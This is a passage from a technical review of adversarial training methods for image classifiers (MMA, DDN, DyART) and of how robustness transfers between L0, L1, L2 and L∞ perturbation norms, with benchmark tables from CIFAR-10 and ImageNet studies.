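Training with a fixed perturbation budget treats images near the decision boundary the same as images far from it. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) worked out how this affects each kind of image.

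Suppose the budget is 0.5, a picture's distance to the boundary is 2.0, and the strongest change within the budget leaves the picture correctly classified with a margin of 4. An update that raises this margin to 5 pushes the margin-4 contour outwards. That contour lies between the picture and the boundary, so the update raises a lower bound on the picture's distance to the boundary.

If a picture lies 0.1 from the decision boundary and the training budget is 0.5, the strongest change within the budget goes well past the boundary and might put the wrong class ahead by 3. An update that cuts this lead to 2 pushes the contour where the wrong class leads by 3 farther from the picture. But that contour lies beyond the boundary, so the update raises only an upper bound on the picture's distance to the boundary. The distance may stay at 0.1 or even shrink. The update is certain to act on the distance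 itself only when the budget equals that distance.

The theory predicts training problems when the budget is large and most pictures are still close to the boundary. In L∞ on CIFAR-10, training at 24/255 did collapse, with accuracy of about 10% with or without an attack, which is chance level for ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the training data, the model reached 58% accuracy on clean pictures and 41% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

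### Training on DDN examples

Rony and colleagues replaced the worst change within a budget with the smallest change that causes an error, up to a cap $\varepsilon_{\max}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\hat\delta,\,y)\big],\qquad \lVert\hat\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_{\max}.$$

For each batch of pictures, the method has three steps:

1. Run DDN for 100 steps on each picture to find a small change $\hat\delta$ that fools the current model.
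2. If the change is longer than the cap, shorten it to the cap.
3. Update the model to give the changed pictures their correct labels.

With a cap of 1, a picture 0.2 from the boundary gets a change of about 0.2, just enough to cross it, while a picture 1.6 away gets a change of 1, which doesn't fool the model. The method therefore adapts the size of the change for pictures near the boundary and works much like fixed-budget training for the rest. Rony and colleagues acknowledged that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of Madry's version, but pointed out that PGD only approximates the maximum those guarantees depend on.

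The researchers capped the L2 norm of the training perturbations at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained a network normally for 200 epochs and then on DDN examples for 30. They tested each model with three minimal-perturbation attacks and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their model's robust accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for a model published by Madry's team. On MNIST, at a budget of 1.5, the figures were 87.2% and 67.3%.

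Madry's models were almost certainly trained in L∞, which could explain this apparently large gain over ordinary adversarial training. The MNIST model's clean accuracy, 98.53%, is identical to that of the L∞ model listed under Madry's name in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack. An L2-trained model ought to do better in L2, whichever attack supplied its training examples.

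Croce and Hein's own tests allow a fairer comparison. They ran AutoAttack on several CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 robustness, including two by Engstrom's and Rice's teams that appear to have used ordinary fixed-budget training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| Rice | 88.7% | 67.7% |
| Rony (DDN examples) | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Ding (MMA) | 88.0% | 66.1% |

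The networks and training settings differ, so gaps of one to three points may not come from the training method. The table shows no advantage for training on minimal perturbations. The DDN-trained model's protection was real, because AutoAttack, which consists mostly of fixed-budget attacks, lowered its score by only 1.2 points. Robustness learned from minimal perturbations therefore carried over to fixed-budget attacks within the same norm.

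### MMA training

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, makes the distance itself the objective. (Its makers use "margin" for the distance from a picture to the boundary.) Let $d_\theta(x)$ be that distance. MMA minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i)\big)\ +\ \beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_j,y_j).$$

The first sum covers images that the model classifies correctly and rewards greater distance up to $d_{\max}$. The second covers images that it misclassifies, which have no distance to increase yet. β sets the balance between the two sums.

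Gradient descent needs to know how $d_\theta(x)$ changes with the parameters, which isn't obvious, because the distance is itself the answer to a search. Ding and colleagues proved that the search can stay out of the calculation. Once it has found the nearest boundary point, reducing the model's error at that point moves the boundary outwards, provided the step is small enough. In practice, each batch goes through four steps:

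1. Separate the pictures that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct picture, run PGD at the distance recorded in the previous pass, then use binary search along the direction it found to locate the boundary.
3. Record the new distance, and keep the boundary example if the distance is below $d_{\max}$.
4. Update the model on the wrong pictures, the correct pictures and the boundary examples, with weights of 1, 1/3 and 2/3.

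The original objective did not include correctly classified clean images. Without them, the loss became so flat around the training images that it was hard to find the decision boundary with PGD, which weakened the training.

Ding and colleagues tested their L∞ models on CIFAR-10 with many runs of PGD and with adversarial images made against the other models. The last column averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. TRADES is a fixed-budget method with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

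| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 30.5% |

MMA nearly matched the first model's clean accuracy and kept much of the second model's robustness at 16/255. It also left fewer training images near the decision boundary: in an L2 experiment, 20.4% were within 0.05 of it after MMA, compared with 37.8% after fixed-budget training. But the fixed budget in that experiment was 2.5, five times the usual one, and fixed-budget training should do worst at large budgets.

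The MMA model's L∞ result didn't hold up under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.2% to 41.4%, while Madry's model fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The MMA model was unusually hard to attack through cross-entropy. AutoAttack's cross-entropy component alone left it at 50.1%, almost nine points above the combined result, whereas the difference for Madry's model was under one point. Perhaps the flat loss that Ding and colleagues had noticed in training partly remained and made their PGD tests overestimate its robustness. In L2, AutoAttack lowered the MMA model's score by only 0.1 points. On MNIST, at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the MMA model stayed ahead of Madry's, with 91.4% against 88.5%.

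### DyART

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (a different Xu from the one behind feature squeezing), measured what each training update does to the boundary. If $\hat x$ is the boundary point nearest to a picture and $\dot\theta$ is the rate at which training changes the parameters, the distance grows at the speed

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot\dot\theta}{\lVert\nabla_x m(\hat x)\rVert_q},$$

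where $m$ is the margin. The numerator is how fast the update raises the margin at $\hat x$. The denominator is how steeply the margin falls with distance there, and it uses the L2 norm for L2 distances and the L1 norm for L∞ distances. In the two-pixel model, the margin falls by 5 per unit of distance, so an update that raises it by 0.1 everywhere moves the boundary out by 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.22.

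Xu and colleagues applied one update of ordinary adversarial training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. Of the images less than 8/255 from the decision boundary, the boundary moved towards 28.8% of them in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update had used those same images.

Their own method, DyART, gives priority to the pictures closest to the boundary. It minimizes

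$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{\text{correct}}h\big(d_\theta(x_i)\big),\qquad h(d)=\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha d}\ \text{ if } d<r_0,\ \text{ else } 0.$$

The penalty $h$ falls with distance and falls fastest near zero, so moving a close boundary outwards reduces it more than moving a distant one. Beyond $r_0$ a picture no longer counts. A larger α strengthens the priority for close pictures, and λ weighs robustness against clean accuracy. Unlike MMA, DyART also includes the steepness from the speed formula when it computes the gradient of the distance. Training works as follows:

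1. Train normally for ten passes, because the method needs pictures that the model already gets right.
2. For each correct picture, run 20 steps of a modified FAB attack to find a nearby boundary point.
3. Discard points that fail a check of their quality, about 5% of them.
4. Update the model with the gradient of the objective above.

The original FAB attack needs a backward pass for every class at every step. Xu and colleagues replaced the highest wrong logit with a smooth approximation that combines all the wrong logits, so one backward pass is enough. The approximate boundary always lies slightly inside the real one, so increasing the distance to it raises a lower bound on the true distance. Twenty steps are too few to find the exact closest point in L∞, and the check on the quality of the points found leaves out the condition they would fail.

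Xu and colleagues trained all the models below on the same type of network and tested them with AutoAttack in L∞ on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 35.7% | 20.8% |

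DyART gained 1.5 points over ordinary adversarial training at the standard budget and 4.7 points at twice that budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 18.0% at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for ordinary adversarial training. These scores are less likely to shrink than MMA's were, because they were already measured with AutoAttack.

MMA did worse than ordinary training in every column, by nine points at 8/255. Xu and colleagues had a stake in that comparison, but it agrees in direction with Croce and Hein's result for the model that Ding's team trained.

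### Does aiming at the closest error help?

The clearest practical benefit is that the trainer no longer has to guess the right perturbation budget, which helps when the size of the attacker's changes is unknown. When Ding and colleagues raised $d_{\max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255, MMA's clean accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 84.4%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.4% to 47.2%. Raising a fixed budget from 8/255 to 24/255 made the model collapse. However, gradually raising the budget during training also prevented the collapse.

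There is little evidence that training against minimal perturbations improves accuracy on unmodified images. DyART's clean accuracy matched that of ordinary training, and MMA's highest clean accuracy came with lower robustness at 8/255. DyART improved robustness over a wider range of budgets, but TRADES, which trains at a single budget, was slightly more robust at 12/255 and 16/255, though its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

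The case for tailoring training to each picture is also weaker than the theory suggests. DyART weights a picture at distance $d$ from the boundary by $e^{-\alpha d}$. In its main CIFAR-10 experiment, α was 3 and the range $r_0$ was 16/255, or 0.063, so a picture at the edge of the range still had 83% of the weight of one on the boundary. In separate runs, Xu and colleagues set α to 0, which weights every picture within range equally. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was then 49.7%, compared with 50.0% at α = 8 and 46.3% for ordinary adversarial training, so nearly all of the improvement remained. The main effect of prioritizing the closest pictures was to raise clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lower robust accuracy at 16/255 by 1.2 points.

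Other attempts to give vulnerable images more weight did worse than weighting all images equally. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD can flip in few steps, scored 38.2% at 8/255 in the main comparison, 15 points below ordinary adversarial training. MAIL, which sets weights by the margin, lowered TRADES from 54.3% to 50.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that neither the number of steps nor the margin reliably measures distance to the decision boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because MMA searches for the boundary directly and still did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

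## Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

A proof of robustness in L1, L2 or L∞ also covers some changes in the other two norms, because the norms limit one another. For any change $\delta$ to a picture with $n$ values,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \le\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1\ \le\ \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \le\ n\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt n$ is about 55.4. Suppose a proof shows that a model withstands every L2 change of up to 0.5. A change with an L1 norm of 0.5 is at most 0.5 in L2, so the proof covers it. In L∞, an attacker who moves every value by $e$ makes an L2 change of $55.4e$, so the proof covers L∞ changes only up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255. The usual tests use larger budgets of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞.

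The same arithmetic gives the guarantee that each of the usual budgets implies for the other norms:

| Proven robust up to | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 12 | 12 values | 12 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 |
| L2 = 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L∞ = 8/255 | none | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8/255 |

Of the L1, L2 and L∞ proofs, the L∞ proof guarantees the least in other norms, because changing a single value by 9/255 exceeds its limit. Only the L1 proof covers any L0 attacks. Changing up to 12 values by at most 1 each stays within its limit of 12, whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 exceeds the L2 and L∞ limits. An L0 proof guarantees nothing in the other norms, because a perturbation that is tiny in those norms can still change every value.

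### Two models with the same L2 distance

These guarantees have to hold for every possible model, and a particular model may do much better. For a linear model with margin $m$ and weights $w$, the distance to the boundary has an exact formula in each norm:

$$d_1=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_\infty},\qquad d_2=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2},\qquad d_\infty=\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_1}.$$

An L1 attacker does best by putting the whole change into the most influential value, so the attack's effect depends only on the largest absolute weight. An L∞ attacker changes every value at once, so the effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

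Take two linear models of CIFAR-10 pictures, both with a margin of 1 and a weight vector of length 1. One spreads its weight evenly, giving each value a weight of 1/55.4, and the other puts all its weight on a single value. If we ignore the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1, their distances are:

| Model | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 (4.6/255) |
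| One weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the usual budgets, the even model withstands L1 and L2 attacks but not L∞ attacks, while the one-weight model withstands L2 and L∞ attacks but not L1 attacks. Even a perfect L2 attack would score the two models the same at every budget, although their L1 and L∞ distances each differ by a factor of 55. Carlini and Wagner's advice to establish robustness in L2 can't work as a general rule, because a defence may stop every L2 change of up to 0.5 and still fail at the standard budget in another norm.

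Adversarial training pushes a linear model towards one of these extremes. The worst L∞ change of size at most ε lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so training against it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and favours a model that relies on few inputs. The worst L1 change of size at most ε lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$, so training against it penalizes the largest absolute weight and favours a model that relies on many inputs. This is a reason to expect poor transfer between L1 and L∞ in deep networks, but it doesn't prove it, because a deep network is only approximately linear, and only near each picture.

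### Combining an L1 and an L∞ guarantee

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, asked how much L2 robustness follows from having both extremes at once. If a model withstands every change within $\varepsilon_1$ in L1 and every change within $\varepsilon_\infty$ in L∞, the shortest change outside both sets has an L2 length of

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{n-1}} .$$

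With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞, a model robust in both norms is guaranteed to be robust to L2 changes smaller than 0.218. The L1 guarantee alone gives 0.217, so the L∞ guarantee adds little. The smallest L2 change that neither guarantee covers moves one input value by 8/255 and all the others by about 1/255.

A linear model gets much more. Each squared weight is at most the largest weight times that weight's own size, so $\lVert w\rVert_2^2\le\lVert w\rVert_1\lVert w\rVert_\infty$. Putting this into the distance formulas gives

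$$d_2\ \ge\ \sqrt{d_1\,d_\infty}.$$

In the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, with weights of 3 and 4, the L1 distance is 1/4 and the L∞ distance is 1/7. These give a lower bound of 0.189 on the L2 distance, which is actually 0.2. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L∞, the bound is $\sqrt{12\times 8/255}=0.614$, which is more than the 0.5 that L2 tests use.

Croce and Hein used geometry to prove a slightly sharper version. The boundary of a linear model is flat, so if it doesn't cross either set of changes, it also doesn't cross any straight line between them. Together, these lines form the convex hull of the two sets, which is much larger than the two sets alone. A curved boundary can enter the space between the sets, so the result doesn't hold for deep networks in general.

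Croce and Hein (2021) later tested whether the linear bound holds approximately for neural networks. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, they briefly retrained an L∞-robust network on L1 and L∞ attacks together, using several pairs of budgets with the same product, from 6 (L1) and 16/255 (L∞) to 24 and 4/255. Across these pairs, the L2 guarantee that holds for every model ranges from 0.13 to 0.44, while the linear bound stays at about 0.61. The curves of robustness against L2 perturbation size were similar for every pair, as the linear bound predicts, so the networks behaved much like linear models in at least this respect.

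A model may be robust even when verification can't prove it. In the 2019 paper, Croce and Hein examined an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method for provable L∞ robustness. They allowed changes of up to 1 in L1, 0.3 in L2 or 0.1 in L∞. Their attacks produced errors on only 4.8% of 1,000 test digits, but their verification programs couldn't certify any digit in all three norms. The true error rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 100%, so the rest of the evidence on transfer comes from attacks.

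### An early L1 attack

In 2017, Madry's team invited other researchers to attack its adversarially trained MNIST network, on condition that they changed no pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, ignored the condition. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini and Wagner objective:

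$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

With β = 0 this is the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack. A larger β favours changes to fewer pixels. Sharma and Chen crafted images on three undefended networks with the same design as Madry's and then tested the images on the defended one. On 1,000 digits, with any wrong label counting as a success, they found:

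| Attack | κ | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.01 | 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.01 | 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| PGD | – | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

At κ = 10, adding the L1 penalty raised the success rate eightfold while the average L1 change fell. PGD succeeded even more often, but it covered the digits with visible noise, and its changes were about eight times as large in L1 as those of the elastic-net attack at κ = 30. At the same L∞ size of 0.8, the elastic-net images looked much cleaner. Sharma and Chen concluded that L∞ alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is.

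These results don't contradict the defence's own claim, because the average change in every row exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen's test was also weak, because they crafted the images on undefended networks. When Pintor and colleagues attacked an L∞-trained MNIST network directly, the median L1 change was only 2.95. Sharma and Chen were therefore right that L∞ training left the model vulnerable to L1 attacks, but their experiment probably understated how vulnerable it was.

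They also tested whether training with a larger L∞ budget, which includes more of the L1 changes, would help. At a budget of 0.3, the retrained network classified 91% of attacked digits correctly. At 0.4 and above, training collapsed, and the network classified only about 10% or 11% of digits correctly even when they were clean.

### One network, three training norms

A fair test of transfer changes the training norm and keeps everything else the same. Croce and Hein did this in 2021 with a ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They trained it from scratch on attacks in each norm and tested it in all three at the usual budgets, with results averaged over three runs:

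| Training norm | Clean accuracy | L1 = 12 | L2 = 0.5 | L∞ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 85.9% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 22.1% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 25.3% | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| L∞ | 84.0% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 48.1% |

All three networks do well against L2 attacks. Training on L1 attacks gives 94% of the robust accuracy that training on L2 attacks gives, and training on L∞ attacks gives 87%. Robustness transfers much less well from L2 to the other norms. Against L∞ attacks, the L2-trained network has 57% of the robust accuracy of the network trained on those attacks, and against L1 attacks the equivalent figure is 43%. Transfer is worst from L∞ to L1, where the figure is only about a tenth.

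A linear model can reproduce the difference between L2 and L1. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs with a weight of 1 and one input with a weight of 10, and its L∞ distance is 8/255. From the formulas above, its L2 distance is 0.96, nearly twice the usual budget. Its L1 distance is 3.2, about a quarter of the usual budget, because an L1 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the input with the weight of 10. A few sensitive inputs are enough to ruin L1 robustness, while L2 robustness depends more on the weights as a whole.

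The L2 scores also depend on the size of the budget. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. A network that withstands changes of that length in some directions may easily withstand changes of length 0.5 in most others. With a larger L2 budget, the transfer from L∞ would probably look weaker.

### Thirty defences in four norms

Scionis and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 published defences in July 2026, using the minimal-perturbation ensembles that they had built. Their whole-curve score, which the section on larger changes used for L2, is the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). To calculate it in one norm, write $d_i$ for the smallest change found on picture $i$ for the model under test, and $d_i^{*}$ for the largest such distance that any model in the pool achieves on that picture. Then

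$$\text{DOI}=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i^{*}} .$$

Suppose one model has distances of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 on three pictures and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The larger distances on each picture are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6, which add up to 3.4. The first model scores 3.0/3.4, or 88%, and the second scores 2.7/3.4, or 79%.

The DOI doesn't require a choice of budget, but it depends on which models are in the pool. Adding one very robust model lowers every other model's score, and a score of 80 in L1 may not mean the same protection as 80 in L2. Robust accuracy at a stated budget is easier to interpret, so the next table gives it for seven of the models, each listed under its lead researcher's name. The figures come from the 12,000-query ensembles on 1,000 images. The budgets for CIFAR-10 are the usual ones, and those for ImageNet are 40 in L1, 3.0 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞.

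| Model | Dataset | Training norm | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Engstrom | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 4.7% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Xu (DyART) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 9.5% | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| Jiang | CIFAR-10 | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Zhong | CIFAR-10 | L0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Singh | ImageNet | L∞ | 40.7% | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Salman | ImageNet | L∞ | 3.2% | 1.6% | 39.6% |

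The Gowal and Jiang models are a real counterpart to the two linear models. At the usual L2 budget they differ by half a point, which could easily be chance on 1,000 pictures. Jiang's model leads by 44 points in L1, and Gowal's leads by 31 in L∞. An evaluator who ran only an L2 attack at that budget would have called them equally robust.

Becoming more robust in L∞ doesn't seem to help much in L1. Gowal's model beats Engstrom's by 15 points in L∞ but by only 3 in L1. The pool includes 12 CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ attacks. One of them, by Stutz's team, scores zero everywhere because its defence relies partly on rejecting suspicious inputs, which these tests don't allow. The other 11 score 51–68% in L∞ and 58–70% in L2, but only 4–15% in L1. The model with the highest L1 score has the lowest L∞ score of the 11.

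DyART, the method from the previous section that moves the nearest parts of the boundary outwards, fits the same pattern. The model tested here, which is stronger than the one in that section's table, does well in L2, but its 9.5% in L1 is ordinary for an L∞-trained model. So there is no sign here that training on the smallest L∞ changes protects better against the smallest L1 changes than training at a fixed L∞ budget does.

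The norm used in training matters even when the network design is the same. Rade's team published two ResNet-18 models, one trained for L∞ and one for L2. The L∞ model scores 57.4% in L∞ but 4.4% in L1, while the L2 model scores 44.0% in L∞ and 43.6% in L1. If someone has to train on only one norm without knowing which one the attacker will use, L2 looks like the better choice from this pair. However, the ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained in L2 scored only 27.3% in L∞ and 25.3% in L1, so the training recipe must also matter a good deal.

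There is no standard L0 budget in this comparison, so only the DOI covers all four norms. For the five CIFAR-10 models in the table above it gives:

| Model | Training norm | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| Engstrom | L∞ | 24.7 | 22.2 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Xu (DyART) | L∞ | 35.2 | 27.8 | 57.3 | 79.5 |
| Jiang | L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
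| Zhong | L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |

Gowal's model ranks first among the 20 CIFAR-10 models for L∞ robustness, but 13th for L0, 14th for L1 and 16th for L2. Jiang's model ranks first for L1 and third for both L0 and L2.

Robustness transfers much better from L1 to L0 than from L0 to L1. Jiang's L1-trained model is among the best in L0, while Zhong's L0-trained model ranks first in L0 but 18th in L1. This is consistent with the guarantees at the start of this section, since an L1 limit covers every change to a few values but an L0 limit doesn't cover a slight change to all of them. Training on extreme changes to a few pixels may not expose a model to small changes spread across the picture, which an L1 attacker can make.

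### Why do some L∞ defences transfer better?

Singh's and Salman's ImageNet models were both trained on L∞ attacks. Singh's is 12 points more robust than Salman's in L∞, and the gap is larger in L2 (31.3% against 1.6%) and L1 (40.7% against 3.2%). The L∞ gap seems far too small to explain the other two.

The ten ImageNet models in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues were all trained on L∞, but their L1 and L2 scores fall into two groups. Five models score between 32% and 41% in L1 and between 15% and 31% in L2. The other five score about 8% or less in L1 and at most 5% in L2. The L∞ scores have no such gap. Debenedetti's model, from the first group, scores 46.1% in L∞, 36.1% in L1 and 25.6% in L2. Chen's, from the second, scores 45.3%, 8.1% and 4.8%. The groups must therefore differ in something other than the training norm or the level of L∞ robustness.

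The teams used different network designs and training procedures, so a comparison of Singh's model with Salman's can't isolate the cause. Croce and Hein tested some more closely matched models, also trained on L∞ attacks. Two of them are ResNet-50s, which are convolutional networks. The other two, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another. The budgets were 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1:

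| Model | Source | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Engstrom | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Bai | 36.7% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S | Bai | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| XCiT-S | Debenedetti | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |

Bai's team trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The ResNet-50 is slightly more robust in L∞, but the transformer is more than twice as robust in L2. This is good evidence that network design affects transfer, although four models are a small sample and Bai's two networks may have differed in training details.

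Extra training data looks like a weaker explanation, at least on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein also measured five L∞-trained convolutional networks on that dataset. The three trained with extra images scored 8.0%, 8.1% and 10.8% in L1, and the other two scored 5.0% and 8.5%. The largest network used extra data and had the highest L∞ score, 65.6%, but scored only 8.1% in L1. ImageNet models might respond differently to more data, and these results don't separate the effect of data from the effects of the many other training choices.

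The transformers had almost no robustness left at an L1 budget of 255, whereas Debenedetti's model kept 36.1% at a budget of 40 in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues. Whether L∞ robustness seems to transfer to L1 on ImageNet can therefore depend on which of these two published budgets an evaluator picks.

### L1 attacks without large single-value changes

The results so far might suggest that L1 and L∞ attackers make entirely different changes. In 2019, Croce and Hein found something similar on undefended networks. On all of their datasets, no adversarial examples from their L1 attack stayed within their L∞ budget, and vice versa.

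The two linear models from earlier suggest that this could depend on the network. With the one-weight model, an L1 attacker has to move a single value by 1. With the even model, the attacker needs a total change of 55.4 but can divide it in any way, including so evenly that no value moves by more than 4.6/255. A standard L1 attack might concentrate its change even when it doesn't have to.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this on real networks in October 2026. They ran three L1 attacks with a limit on how far any single value could move, known as a cap, in addition to the L1 budget:

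- APGD-L1, the L1 version of the attack in AutoAttack;
- SLIDE, a form of PGD that changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step;
- FMN, the minimal-perturbation attack from the section on costs.

After every step, they moved the change to the nearest point that satisfied the L1 budget, the cap and the limits on pixel values. They then lowered the cap from 64/255 to 2/255 in stages and recorded the smallest cap at which each attack kept at least 95% of its original success. The L1 budget was 20 on ImageNet and 4 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives some of their results, counting only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack.

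| Model | Attack | Smallest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FMN | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | FMN | 16/255 | 76.0% | 74.0% |

In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended model, a cap of 32/255 or lower was enough. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the largest single change fell by a median of 80%.

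The attacks must account for the cap while they search. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished FMN perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, only 4% still worked, compared with about 92% when FMN searched under the cap. For APGD-L1, 47% still worked after clipping. An evaluator who only clipped would have wrongly concluded that L1 attacks depend on large single-value changes. Xu and colleagues' test of feature squeezing had the same weakness.

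In 8 of the 18 combinations, the smallest cap was no larger than the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets or 4/255 for ImageNet. The successful changes in those cases satisfied both an L1 limit and a standard L∞ limit. The L1 and L∞ threat models therefore overlap, and undefended networks often fail inside the overlap. Croce and Hein found no shared examples because they looked only at the examples each attack returned.

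Spreading a change also shortens it in L2. Shirian and colleagues measured how widely each attack spread its changes by dividing the squared L1 norm by the squared L2 norm, which gives $k$ if exactly $k$ values change by equal amounts. For APGD-L1 on CIFAR-10, comparing changes of matched L1 size, the median of this measure rose from 37 without the cap to 90 with it. For a change with an L1 norm of 4, that would reduce the L2 length from 0.66 to 0.42, which is inside the usual L2 budget. (These lengths are calculated from the medians.)

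Despite the overlap, L∞ training may not protect against L1 attacks in general. It should stop many of the spread-out changes, but an L1 attacker can still concentrate the same total change on a few values. Shirian and colleagues found signs of this in XCiT models trained on L∞ attacks, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Against these models, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap they tried, including 64/255. Against an L1-trained ResNet-18, it lost no more than 5% with a cap of 32/255.

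SLIDE didn't show the same pattern. On the ImageNet XCiT model, its success rate didn't drop under a cap of 4/255. But it succeeded on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for APGD-L1, so it probably missed the concentrated changes that APGD-L1 found.

The 97% figure for undefended models is also inexact, because the attacks without a cap were not always as strong as they could have been. On the ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of pictures with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never do worse without a cap. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, running APGD-L1 five times instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 points to 2. The attacks may therefore appear to keep more of their success under a cap than they would if the uncapped attacks were stronger.

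## Does it carry over to rotations, distortions and patches?

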